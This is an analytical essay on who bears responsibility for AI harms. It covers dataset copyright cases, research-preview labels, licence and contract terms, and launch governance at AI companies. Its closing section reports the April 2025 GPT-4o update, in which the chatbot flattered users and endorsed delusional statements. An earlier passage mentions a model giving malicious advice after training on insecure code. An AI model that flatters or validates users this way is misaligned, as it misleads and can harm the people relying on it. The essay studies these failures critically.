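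The German photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION for copying one of his pictures. LAION had downloaded the picture from a picture agency's website to check that it matched its description, as the Hamburg appeal court (Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht) explains in *KI und Urheberrecht*. IPWatchdog's *German Court Says Non-Commercial AI Training Data Meets Scientific Research Exception* (2024) notes that the case concerns only this copying, not the training of a model or the images it generates.

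Robert Kneschke lost his case against LAION in September 2024 and his appeal in December 2025. The appeal court let LAION use a copyright exception for scientific data mining because it is a non-commercial association that does AI research, according to Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)*. The court also found that LAION could rely on the general data-mining exception, which is open to companies. Freshfields' *AI training copyright part 2* explains that an owner can opt out of the general exception, but that the opt-out in this case was not machine-readable.

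This weakens the laundering charge for Kneschke's photo, because a company could have copied the picture itself under the general exception. LAION's research status matters much more when an owner has opted out properly, but even then a company could not simply rely on that status. LAION-5B consists of links, so anyone who trains a model on it has to download the images again and needs a legal basis for doing so. Similarly, a lawyer quoted by Law360 (2024) did not consider the first ruling a blanket permission to train AI on copyrighted works.

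German law also withholds the scientific exception from a research organisation if a company has decisive influence over it and preferential access to its results. The first court found that Kneschke had not shown that this applied to LAION. Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard his further appeal on 3 September 2026, as reported in Deutschlandfunk's *Fotograf klagt am Bundesgerichtshof gegen KI-Training* (2026). Its decision is due on 17 December, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026).

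In its London lawsuit, Getty accused Stability of copying millions of its pictures for training. It dropped that claim because it had no evidence that the training happened in the United Kingdom, so the judge never decided who was responsible for the copying. She still had to decide who was responsible for releasing the first versions of Stable Diffusion on CompVis's pages.

Getty relied on emails in which Mostaque called Stable Diffusion "our" model and discussed when to launch it. The judge thought collaborators would naturally write this way. She also noted that the licence named Rombach, Esser and "contributors" as the copyright owners, and that CompVis had described the weights as "research artifacts". Stability had funded, helped develop and publicised the model, but she found that the company was not directly liable for the release on the university group's pages.

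However, Getty had expressly given up arguing that Stability was jointly liable with the researchers. The judge explained that helping, commissioning or even procuring someone else's infringement does not create direct liability. She was not asked to decide the separate question of whether a funder shares liability with the academics it supports.

Stability accepted that it had offered the same models through its API and, in one case, DreamStudio. Legal responsibility for identical weights therefore depended on where a user had accessed them. This is a poor way to assign blame, since the training data and its faults were the same everywhere, though it may be a sensible way to decide who committed an infringement.

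Getty won a small part of the case. Some generated images contained imitations of its watermarks because the researchers had trained the model on watermarked pictures, and the judge held that a few of these images infringed Getty's trade marks. She called her findings "historic and extremely limited in scope" (reproduced in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Mrs Justice Joanna Smith decision in Getty Images v Stability AI*, 2025). Stability had argued that users were responsible for what they generated. Getty emphasised in its statement on the ruling that the court had rejected this argument and held the model provider responsible.

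Getty's remaining copyright claim failed because the model did not store copies of Getty's photographs. In a second judgment the following month, the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on that point and said reasonable lawyers might disagree about it. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

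Getty did not sue the university or LAION. Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says* describes a newer American case, also against companies, in which a car-photography business accuses Stability, Runway and the art website DeviantArt of using at least 100,000 of its pictures without permission.

### From computer-vision papers to surveillance patents

Few research projects are documented by as many emails as Stable Diffusion, so studies of how often academic work reaches industry have to use cruder evidence, such as patents. In a 2025 study in *Nature*, Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Abeba Birhane and colleagues examined more than 19,000 papers from 1990 to 2020 from CVPR, a leading conference on computer vision (software that interprets images), and more than 23,000 patents that cited them.

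The number of papers linked to patents that enable surveillance was five times as high in the 2010s as in the 1990s, according to the English summary in Nature Asia's *コンピュータービジョンの研究が監視技術にどのように活用されているか* (2025). In a random sample of 100 papers and patents, 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about people. Trinity College Dublin, Birhane's university, reports that Microsoft produced the most such work, followed by Carnegie Mellon University and MIT. A company's own researchers often write the paper, so the work does not always pass from a university to a company.

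The fivefold figure is a count, and the conference published far more papers in the 2010s than in the 1990s, so some of the increase would have happened even if researchers' interests had stayed the same. The study also defined surveillance broadly, to include analysing homes, streets and offices as well as recognising faces. Detecting people has other uses too, such as stopping a car from hitting a pedestrian.

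Kalluri and colleagues also criticised papers that refer to people as "objects", calling this "obfuscating language" in a passage quoted in The Week's *5-fold surge in research linked to surveillance-enabling patents study finds* (2025). "Object" is an ordinary technical term for anything a program locates in a picture, so most authors probably were not trying to hide anything. The term can still make a reader, or an ethics reviewer, less likely to notice that the objects are people.

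A patent that cites a paper is evidence that someone saw a connection between the research and an invention. The citation does not show that anyone built the invention, or that the invention needed the paper, because applicants and patent examiners also cite work as background. Oxford Internet Institute's *Wake up call for AI* (2025) carefully describes most of the patents as ones that "can be used in" surveillance. Patents are still better evidence of application than the number of papers. *Surveillance in the CV Literature*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, names patents and camera installations as more direct indicators.

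A citation made ten years later is weak evidence that an individual researcher's work caused the later use, and almost no evidence that the researcher is to blame. The overall pattern of citations matters more for foreseeability. Someone who publishes a better way to follow people across several cameras can no longer say they couldn't have imagined its use in surveillance. Birhane suggests that researchers could refuse to work on surveillance projects or protest against them, which is reasonable to ask of people who can foresee the application.

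### What happens to copies after a withdrawal

Researchers can take a dataset offline if it turns out to have a serious fault. In 2020, researchers at MIT and New York University permanently withdrew 80 Million Tiny Images, a dataset they had created more than a decade earlier. They had searched the web for tens of thousands of nouns and saved the results as pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. Prabhu and Birhane found that the nouns included racist and misogynistic slurs, which had become labels for pictures of people. The dataset's creators apologised and asked everyone else to stop using it and delete their copies. They decided against repairing it because the pictures were too small and too numerous for anyone to check reliably by eye.

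The researchers who withdrew Tiny Images could not enforce their request that others stop using it. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which consist of pictures that other researchers selected from Tiny Images and relabelled, remain in wide use. The new labels are harmless words such as "frog" and "truck", so their continued use is not necessarily a failure. But withdrawing a dataset leaves the datasets derived from it in circulation, whether or not they share its fault.

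In 2016, Microsoft researchers published MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of about ten million photographs of roughly 100,000 people, taken from the web. The "celebrities" included journalists and academics who had never agreed to take part, some of them critics of surveillance. Face recognition companies used the dataset, including SenseTime and Megvii in China. Microsoft removed it in 2019 after the artist Adam Harvey and the *Financial Times* investigated it. The company said that the dataset's site was for academic purposes and that the employee who ran it had left.

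Before MS-Celeb-1M was withdrawn, others had cleaned up its photographs and republished them under new names. Kenny Peng, Arunesh Mathur and Arvind Narayanan examined nearly 1,000 papers citing three datasets of faces or people, including MS-Celeb-1M, and reported in 2021 that researchers had kept using withdrawn datasets and versions derived from them. Some may not have known about the withdrawal, since a renamed copy carries no notice of it.

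Withdrawing a dataset also doesn't affect models that companies have already trained on it. Regulators have occasionally ordered companies to delete such models. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete the face-recognition models it had developed with customers' photographs. That order was feasible because Everalbum had both the photographs and the models, but nobody could give a similar order to everyone who had downloaded Stable Diffusion.

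Unlike a permanent withdrawal, LAION's repair lets people who still hold the old list compare it with the new one and delete what LAION removed. But they have to choose to do so, and deleting the entries does not fix models they have already trained.

### What a dataset builder can reasonably do

Defenders of open datasets reply, with good reason, that outsiders found all these faults because they could inspect the data. Thiel could search LAION-5B because LAION had published the links and safety scores, whereas nobody outside OpenAI could search the training data for DALL-E 2, its image generator of the same period. A rule that punished only the faults people can find would favour companies that keep their data secret.

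Openness doesn't replace checking before publication, though. Thiel reported his findings sixteen months after Stable Diffusion's release, by which time people had already downloaded the model hundreds of thousands of times. This delay harmed the children in the pictures, who had no say in it.

LAION-5B is too large to inspect by hand, since viewing one picture a second without a break would take about 185 years. But its builders could have compared the images with digital fingerprints of known abuse material before release, as they did afterwards, and had people examine a sample of the rest. Dataset builders can also record where the data came from and their legal basis for copying it, give people a way to have their pictures removed, and number each version so that users can tell whether theirs is out of date.

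A company that trains on someone else's dataset should repeat the builders' checks, even when the dataset comes from a respected university, because the company makes its own copies of the data, usually has more money than the builders, and knows what it intends to sell. If it also paid for the dataset, as Stability partly did, it should pay for the screening.

It is harder to say whether builders should require users to register before downloading. Registration would give builders a list of people to notify about faults, and neither Microsoft nor MIT had a complete list. But it might also keep out the outsiders who find faults, especially if builders can reject anyone they expect to be critical.

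## Research labels, licences and contract terms that pass responsibility on

Organisations can attach conditions to a release by making people register before they download it. They also call a system a "demo" or "research preview", publish it under a licence, or have customers accept a contract. All of these can shift responsibility towards the system's users. A label mainly affects what the public expects, while a licence gives permission to use something, usually on conditions. A contract creates duties that the parties can enforce against each other.

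### Galactica and ChatGPT

On 15 November 2022 Meta released Galactica, a language model for science, with a website where anyone could try it. VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023) calls it a "research demo" and says its training data included 48 million scientific papers. Meta advertised that it could summarise research, solve maths problems and write encyclopaedia articles. *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can't handle criticism* (2022) quotes a tweet by LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, from the day of the release, which said that a user could type some text and Galactica would "generate a paper with relevant references, formulas, and everything".

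Galactica also produced nonsense that sounded confident. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, warned that it could generate papers that looked authoritative but were wrong, according to the newsletter *Meta released and quickly withdrew a demo of its Galactica language model*. Meta took the demo website down on 17 November. Vice's *Facebook pulls its new AI for science because it's broken and terrible* quotes LeCun as saying that people could no longer have fun by "casually misusing it".

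It is hard to call asking Galactica for a scientific paper misuse when LeCun had suggested doing so, although some users were certainly trying to embarrass Meta. The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022) reports that LeCun also argued that Galactica was a demo and a convenience, like a driving assistant in a car. Unlike a driver, who can see the road, a student reading about an unfamiliar subject may not notice that a reference is invented.

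Meta withdrew the Galactica website but said researchers could still use the model. Snoswell and Burgess (2022), in *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*, pointed out that the code remained available to anyone.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT less than two weeks later. OpenAI (2022) announced it as a free "research preview" and said it wanted feedback on the chatbot's strengths and weaknesses. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it an "early demo of what's possible" (*ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*, The Decoder, 2022). ChatGPT invented facts too. *More Plausible Text, Familiar Failings*, a newsletter article from the following week, describes the same weaknesses in ChatGPT as in earlier language models and reports that a million people had already signed up.

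The two labels were nearly identical, so they can't explain why Meta's product lasted three days and ChatGPT became a huge business. OpenAI had asked people to look for weaknesses, while Meta had promised finished papers to scientists, who care a great deal about whether references exist. ChatGPT also declined some requests, and it may have been more enjoyable to use.

An honest research label has some value, because people who expect mistakes may check more carefully. But it doesn't make a million members of the public research participants in the usual sense, since nobody approved a study or explained its risks to them. Whatever OpenAI called ChatGPT, the company was both its developer and its deployer from the launch, and it began selling a subscription in February 2023. The label did not change the law either. For instance, the research exemption in the EU's AI Act depends on what a model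 is for and whether it has reached the market, not on its label.

### When "preview" is a contract term

In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, a program that used a web browser to do things like order groceries. Like ChatGPT in 2022, it was released as a research preview, but at first only to American subscribers to a $200-a-month plan. Its mistakes could go beyond the wrong answers ChatGPT gave in 2022, because it could act on other people's websites and spend the user's money.

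A contract can give the label "preview" legal consequences. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, customers receive services offered on an "alpha, preview, early access, or beta basis" "as-is", which means that OpenAI makes no promises about their quality. The terms also exclude these services from any indemnity, a promise to cover another party's costs if someone makes a claim against it. OpenAI's agreement with business customers rules out all liability for beta services. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' terms, still recorded that clause in August 2026.

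Google makes a similar distinction. Its April list of the cloud services covered by its indemnity included only "generally available versions" of models such as Gemini (Google, 2026). An earlier version of its terms for software developers, the *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024), also prohibited them from using "Preview" services in production, meaning in products that people use. This suits a preview better than OpenAI's approach, which lets a business put a beta service into its product at its own risk, because warning the business does little for its customers if the model isn't ready for the public.

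Users may also keep the responsibility after a product loses its preview label. According to ConductAtlas, OpenAI added terms in September 2026 for "dots", its autonomous agents. The terms make users responsible for what the agents do on their behalf, including purchases, and require users to supervise them appropriately. Holding users responsible is reasonable for choices they make, such as an agent's spending limit, but less reasonable if someone asks for one box of ibuprofen and the agent orders forty because of a fault only OpenAI could have found.

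### The LLaMA leak

Meta was more cautious with its next major language model. In February 2023 it announced LLaMA and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them, under a licence that prohibited commercial use. A week later the weights were on 4chan, as reported in The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online*. Some people feared that the leak would lead to harmful uses of the model, while others thought that wider access would help safety research.

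The licence gave Meta some legal control over the researchers it had approved. If one of them had sold a product built on LLaMA, Meta could have accused them of breaking the terms. But people who downloaded the weights from 4chan had not agreed to any terms. Meta would have had to rely on something like copyright to act against them, and it is unclear whether copyright protects a model's weights, since a computer produced them. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but it could not remove those on people's own computers.

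Most of the blame for the leak itself belongs to whoever posted the files. But Meta gave complete copies to many people outside the company, and someone had leaked Stable Diffusion during its staged release only months earlier. Meta should have expected that a recipient might share LLaMA, and should have chosen a model it was prepared to see made public. It may have done so, as it released the next version, Llama 2, in July 2023 under a licence that allowed most commercial uses.

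Non-commercial licences are also a poor way to prevent injuries, because non-commercial users can cause harm too. NEDA, which offered the Tessa chatbot, was a charity. Such a licence protects a company's business and lets it describe a release as research. A licence meant to protect the public has to address how people use the model.

### Licences that prohibit harmful uses

Some licences try to pass responsibility on to users. The licence for the first public version of Stable Diffusion allowed commercial use but banned some applications, including giving medical advice. Anyone who passed the model on had to impose the same restrictions. The licence also made users accountable for what they generated and provided the model without a warranty.

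Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot ran on a language model with this kind of licence. The software firm would have broken the terms by letting it answer the question about ibuprofen, and the licensor could have withdrawn its permission. The breach would not give the customer in hospital a right to compensation, because she had not granted the licence. She might be able to use the licence term as evidence that the firm had been warned about medical advice. The term would also show that the developer had foreseen the danger.

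The larger difficulty is enforcement. Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that such restrictions rest on weak legal foundations, partly because neither weights nor outputs may qualify for copyright. Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, summarise Henderson and Lemley's conclusion: these terms will not succeed in privately regulating how people use powerful models. Enforcement also requires someone to notice the violation, and developers usually can't see what people do with a model they run on their own machines.

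Restrictions are easier to enforce when the developer runs the model itself. CREATe, a copyright research centre in Glasgow, describes acceptable-use policies as vaguer and less enforceable than ordinary terms and conditions. However, Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make the company's usage policy part of the contract and let the company suspend a customer who violates it, without having to win a lawsuit first. A developer that has published its weights can't cut off users this way.

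### Who should answer for open weights

In 2026, American officials considered measures that could stop US companies from using Chinese open-weight models, and more than 230 companies and organisations signed a letter defending open weights. Dries Buytaert, who created the open-source publishing software Drupal, also defended them in *Responsibility follows control* (2026).

Buytaert argues that publishing a model's weights divides control among several parties, so each should answer for the decisions it controlled, and users should answer for deliberate misuse. The developer controls training, testing and the decision to release. A website that hosts the files controls the security checks on them and what it displays about their origin. A company that builds a product with the model controls what data and tools the model can reach, and whether a person has to approve its actions. For example,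 a model's command to delete a database can run only if somebody has given the program permission to run it.

He compares this to cars, where manufacturers have to meet safety standards, drivers need a licence, and in many US states a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who then hurts someone. He would let a government block a model's release only if there were clear evidence that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. As of July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model had reached that point, though he expected one to.

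This is a sensible way to divide blame after an accident, but it is harder to use as a rule for the future, because companies can choose how much control to keep. If a developer's responsibility shrank with its control, the developer would have a reason to give up control by publishing its model's weights. Buytaert mostly avoids this problem by counting the release as a decision that the developer must answer for. But a developer should take more care before a release if it will have less control afterwards, and he says little about how much testing it should do for harms short of a catastrophe.

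His comparison with Drupal has a similar weakness. When someone finds a security flaw in Drupal, its volunteers write a fix and tell website owners to install it. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a better version, but a tendency to give bad medical advice may have no small fix, and people who adapted the old version would have to adapt the new one too.

### How a safety rule can backfire

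Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* raises more concern about what developers do when the law puts a duty on somebody else. Its author, with Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari, built a mathematical model of two firms, one that develops a general-purpose AI model and one that adapts it for a particular market. Each decides how much to spend on safety and performance, and a regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either firm or both.

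They found that a weak rule for the downstream firm alone can make the product less safe than no rule at all. A rule is weak if the minimum it sets is no higher than the level of safety the two firms would have reached without it. In an invented example with no rule, the developer contributes 6 units of safety and the software firm 4, for a total of 10. The regulator then requires the software firm to sell a product with at least 9. Because the firm must now reach 9 whatever the developer does, the developer can cut its contribution to 2 and leave the firm to supply 7. The software firm obeys the law and contributes more than before, but the total falls from 10 to 9.

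When the regulator set suitable minimums for both firms, each could invest knowing that the other had to invest too. In some versions of the model, the product became safer and better, and both firms earned more.

The result shows that this kind of backfiring is possible, but the article states that its model does not measure the effect of any actual law. The model also assumes that either firm can supply safety. In the pharmacy case, only the developer could retrain the AI model and only the firms downstream could see that customers were asking about medicines, so neither could fully replace the other. Cuts by the developer are therefore more dangerous, because the software firm may be unable to make up for them.

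Buytaert and the Fast Company article agree more than their titles suggest. Both call for duties at several points in the chain, rather than for the deployer alone. If the mathematical model is right, a legislature that starts with a weak rule for deployers and regulates developers later could make products less safe in the meantime.

### Is safety a property of the model?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2024 that safety is not a property of an AI model, because whether an output does harm depends heavily on context. A language model that writes a polite email asking someone to open an attachment has no information about whether the attachment is an invoice or a virus. Making the model refuse would block many innocent emails. They concluded that defences against misuse should mostly be outside the model, for example in filters that check incoming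 mail.

A developer could easily use the argument that safety is not a property of the model as an excuse, though Narayanan and Kapoor did not intend it as one. In their view, companies and researchers like to think of safety as a property of the model because they could then measure and fix it before release. A developer that gives up that idea has more to think about, including who its customers are and what they are building.

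Critics replied that the argument is about misuse, but many failures involve none. If a model insults people or gives worse answers about some groups in response to ordinary questions, the developer can find the fault and reduce it. Aircraft and medicines are dangerous in the wrong hands, yet governments require them to be safe in normal use. Others objected that a model might do something malicious that nobody had asked for. The GPT-4o experiment, in which training on insecure code led to malicious advice on other subjects, is a small example.

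Leaving safety to filters also has a practical problem. A filter has to interpret a request about as well as the model does, or it will make crude mistakes, like the pharmacy filter that blocked questions about deliveries.

The critics are right about the slogan, but a weaker version of the original point holds. If a model gives wrong advice about drug combinations in 3 of 100 trials, that error rate is a property of the model. Whether the rate is acceptable depends on where people use the model, and it would matter much less in a program that writes dialogue for a hospital drama. The developer therefore has to measure and disclose the rate, and the deployer has to decide whether it is acceptable for its own use.

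### What Anthropic and OpenAI agree with business customers

Contracts between developers and business customers tend to include only the second of these duties. The table compares Anthropic's commercial terms, as they stood in November 2026, with OpenAI's Services Agreement of May 2025. OpenAI's newer version took effect on 1 January 2026, and ConductAtlas shows that it kept the same exceptions to the limit on compensation.

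| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Checking outputs | The customer must judge whether they suit its purpose and whether a person should review them | The customer is solely responsible for how it uses them and for evaluating their accuracy |
| Quality of the service | "As is", with no promise that outputs are accurate | Will match its documentation in all material respects, but otherwise "as is" |
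| Limit on compensation | The customer's fees for the previous 12 months | The same |
| Exceptions to the limit | Indemnities | Indemnities, gross negligence, wilful misconduct and fees that the customer owes |
| Claims the developer will cover | Infringement of intellectual property | The same |
| Claims the customer will cover | Those related to its inputs or data, or to use that breaks certain rules | Those related to its application or content, or to use that breaks the agreement |

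The clauses on checking outputs are partly justified, because the customer knows what it is building. Anthropic also requires customers to warn their users that factual statements may be false, which gives the people at risk some information. But neither clause requires the developer to share its test results. The software firm would have to evaluate the chatbot's accuracy without knowing about the 3 errors in 100, and might have to repeat tests the developer had already paid for.

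Both companies also exclude compensation for indirect losses, such as lost profits. Anthropic's limits apply to negligence, and even to foreseeable damage. Foreseeability is central to whether a company deserves blame, but under this contract it has almost no effect on how much a business customer can recover. OpenAI's exception for gross negligence favours the customer, because a developer that hid a known danger might lose the protection of the limit.

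OpenAI says its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition, and makes customers responsible for following the law if they use them in healthcare. The same document requires users of ChatGPT for Healthcare to check its information and rely on their own professional judgment. A doctor can do this, but the pharmacy's customer asked her question because she had no such judgment to rely on.

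Terms like these result from bargaining, and developers have changed them under pressure. Zuva's *Who pays for generative AI legal troubles* reports that in spring 2023 the only indemnity in Anthropic's public terms was given by the user. Proskauer's *IP indemnity* describes how most AI companies disclaimed all responsibility for outputs at first, but Microsoft, OpenAI and others then began to promise business customers protection against copyright claims. Large customers were afraid of copyright lawsuits, and the developers wanted their business. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's standard terms include a similar promise for people injured by a wrong answer, although the technology doesn't make one impossible.

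### What 86 sets of terms have in common

Two law professors, Newman and Sawicki, studied the public terms of 86 generative AI products. Their assistants collected the terms between January and May 2025. At least two people coded each set of terms, and the professors resolved any differences.

Newman and Sawicki found that 98% of the 86 sets of terms they examined excluded or limited warranties, and 84% capped the damages a user could recover. Fixed caps ranged from $50 to $500, but more providers combined a fixed sum with the amount the user had paid. In 75 of the 86, users had to indemnify the provider, and most of those clauses could apply to any claim arising from use of the service. Only two providers, Adobe Firefly and SummarizeBot, promised users some protection against copyright claims in return. Newman and Sawicki say this turns users into "copyright crumple zones", adapting Elish's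 phrase for operators who take the blame for a machine.

Arbitration was one area where the terms were no worse than elsewhere on the internet. About 55% required it instead of a court case, compared with 66% in an earlier study of online companies generally. The clauses on who pays for arbitration were often neutral or even favourable to users.

Newman and Sawicki report that 85% of the terms had a clause that purported to rule out negligence claims, the figure that matters most for injuries. They counted both statements that people use a service at their own risk and much broader disclaimers of all liability, which a court might treat very differently. They also left out four products for large organisations because those suppliers rely heavily on private contracts, so the study describes the terms that ordinary users and small firms accept. A hospital group or a bank may well have negotiated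 better ones.

A separate analysis, *Terms of (Ab)Use*, found that every set of terms it examined disclaimed assurances about quality, even for paying customers. It also criticised providers for making users solely responsible for outputs while giving them no control over the model and no information about how it works. The business contracts have the same mismatch between duty and knowledge, but an individual user has even less chance of correcting it.

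### Why a contract does not bind the injured customer

A contract binds the parties because they agreed to it. The developer and the software firm can trade away their own rights, for example by agreeing that neither will claim more than a year's fees from the other, but they cannot trade away the rights of a woman who has never heard of either company. If the law lets her sue the developer for her injury, the cap in its contract with the software firm does not reduce her claim.

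The contract can still determine who ends up paying. Suppose the software firm paid the developer $20,000 in the past year and the customer's injury costs $200,000. If the customer sues the pharmacy chain and the chain recovers the money from the software firm, the firm can get at most $20,000 from the developer unless an exception applies. It may get nothing if the contract treats the loss as indirect.

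If she sues the developer instead and wins, the developer may be able to recover the money from the software firm. Under a contract like OpenAI's, the firm has promised to cover claims related to its application, and the cap does not apply to that promise. The firm could therefore owe the full $200,000 for an error that began in the developer's model. Under Anthropic's narrower version, the firm would have to pay if it had broken the usage policy or if the claim was related to what it or its users had typed in. Lawyers could dispute whether a question about ibuprofen meets the second condition. Anthropic also gives up this protection to the extent that a claim arises from its own fraud, wilful misconduct, violation of the law or breach of the agreement.

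An indemnity protects the developer only as far as the company that gave it can pay. If the software firm goes bankrupt, the developer has to pay the customer itself, so it has a reason to care how small customers use its model.

The customer's position is weaker if she has agreed to contract terms herself. The pharmacy's website may have asked her to accept its terms before opening the chat, and someone who puts the same question directly to ChatGPT has accepted OpenAI's. Courts do not enforce every such term. In the United Kingdom, for example, a business cannot exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence. But companies often keep unenforceable clauses in their terms, and Newman and Sawicki think these can still discourage people from making a claim. They recommend that lawmakers void the most one-sided terms and consider penalties for companies that keep using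 them.

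## Launch decisions inside AI companies and the role of safety teams

A developer's contracts bind the company, but people inside it decide whether a model is ready for customers. One way to divide responsibility among them is by how much power each had over the decision. In the pharmacy case, the safety team could report the 3 errors in 100 and recommend a delay, but the managers could stop the launch, so they bear more of the responsibility for it.

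Blame depends on more than power. A manager who never saw the test result may be excused by ignorance, within Thompson's limits. Someone with very little power can still deserve blame for not using it, such as a tester who notices a dangerous fault and doesn't mention it.

### Who tests, advises and decides at OpenAI

An appendix to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's April 2025 policy on severe risks, sets out who approves a launch. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in 2026 to comply with California and European law, still refers readers to that appendix.

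| Task | Who does it | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | OpenAI staff, sometimes with outside evaluators | Measure what the model can do and how well its safeguards work |
| Advice | The Safety Advisory Group | Recommend approval, more tests or stronger safeguards |
| Decision | The chief executive or someone the chief executive designates | Approve or refuse the launch and accept any remaining risk |
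| Oversight | The board and its Safety and Security Committee | Demand reports; the board can reverse a decision |

The leadership can also decide without the advisory group, so the group cannot "filibuster" a launch. The leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses whether to reappoint them, so an adviser who objects often may lose the position. Under the principle about power, the chief executive bears most of the responsibility for a bad launch, and an adviser who gave a clear warning bears little.

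Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the OpenAI board committee that can delay a release over safety concerns. OpenAI gave the committee this authority when it made the committee independent in 2024. But the company's leaders brief the committee on the test results, so how well it can use this authority depends on what they choose to tell it.

These rules cover a narrow set of dangers. The *Preparedness Framework* tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. Its April 2025 version moved persuasion out of the process. The newer framework adds harmful manipulation and loss of control but covers severe harm, such as a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. A chatbot that sends one woman to hospital falls far below that level of harm.

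The newer framework also names OpenAI OpCo LLC in the United States and OpenAI Ireland Limited in the EU as the legal entities that answer to regulators. Regulators therefore know which company to pursue, but not which manager. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assesses twelve frameworks of this kind, notes that new laws increasingly rely on them to hold companies to account, so they matter more than they used to.

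Other developers divide launch decisions a little differently. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision together, then told the board before going ahead. This gave a safety official a share in the decision, and therefore more responsibility for it.

OpenAI's safety leadership became the subject of a public dispute in August 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a *Financial Times* report that the company had disbanded the team responsible for catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said that separate leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Constantin worries that no single team now looks at all the risks together. That could make it harder to notice a risk that falls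 between two subjects, but responsibility is easier to assign now that OpenAI has said the work reports to Jain, whom it had not previously named as head of safety. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI is also revising its safety rules, the *Preparedness Framework*, after its Astra model came close to the most serious threshold for cyberattacks.

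### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

After OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025, the chatbot began to flatter people and encourage their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as endorsing harmful and delusional statements. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of OpenAI's two explanations of the problem.

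The longer explanation, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how the update came about. In one stage of training, the company scores a model's answers on several measures and adjusts the model to produce answers that score higher. The update added a measure based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened the main measure that had limited flattery.

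Before the launch, the updated model went through several kinds of review:

- **Automated tests** of mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness mostly gave good results.
- **Safety tests**, the kind that could block a launch, mostly looked for harm by malicious users. They also covered questions about subjects such as suicide and health, but no launch test measured sycophancy.
- **Expert testers** spent time talking to the model. Some thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style.
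- **A trial with a small number of users**, known as an A/B test because it compares two versions, suggested that people liked the update.

OpenAI then had to decide whether the testers' unease justified holding back an update with good metrics. It launched the update and later called that decision "the wrong call".

The company finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see a problem. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

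Later reporting suggests the warning was more specific. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, *The New York Times*, 2025) reported that users in the trial were more likely to return to ChatGPT each day with the new version, known inside the company as HH. The team responsible for the model's behaviour thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users. According to employees, the team had opened a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in its hands-on testing. Both accounts could be true if the discussion happened outside the formal tests, but then the people who approved the launch either missed it or did not think it important.

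The decision was defensible, because "slightly off" is a vague objection and a company that stopped every update because somebody disliked its tone would rarely release anything. But this update was routine and nobody urgently needed it, so OpenAI could have waited a week, asked the testers what bothered them, and written a test for it.

OpenAI also had little excuse for not foreseeing the problem. It had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its published rules for the model's behaviour discouraged it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues had reported in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that people sometimes prefer a flattering answer to a correct one. Testing which version of a model users prefer is therefore a bad way to detect flattery.

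In its first explanation, on 29 April, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It did not disclose until its second, three days later, that testers had been uneasy and that the company had overruled them. To its credit, OpenAI wrote that interpreting users' feedback was its responsibility, and did not blame the people who had pressed the thumbs-up button.

However, neither explanation identifies the person who approved the launch. "We decided to launch" is in the active voice, unlike the sentence Thompson disliked in the September 11 report, but the "we" includes the testers who had doubts. The testers had used what little power they had. Whoever weighed their doubts against the user trial had far more power, and an outsider still can't tell who that was.

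OpenAI promised to change its process so that problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, could block a launch even if the only evidence was a tester's impression and the user trials looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some updates early, and list known limitations even for small updates. These changes do not give testers a veto, but they make it harder for an executive to claim that testers' concerns were outside the process.

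### The shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

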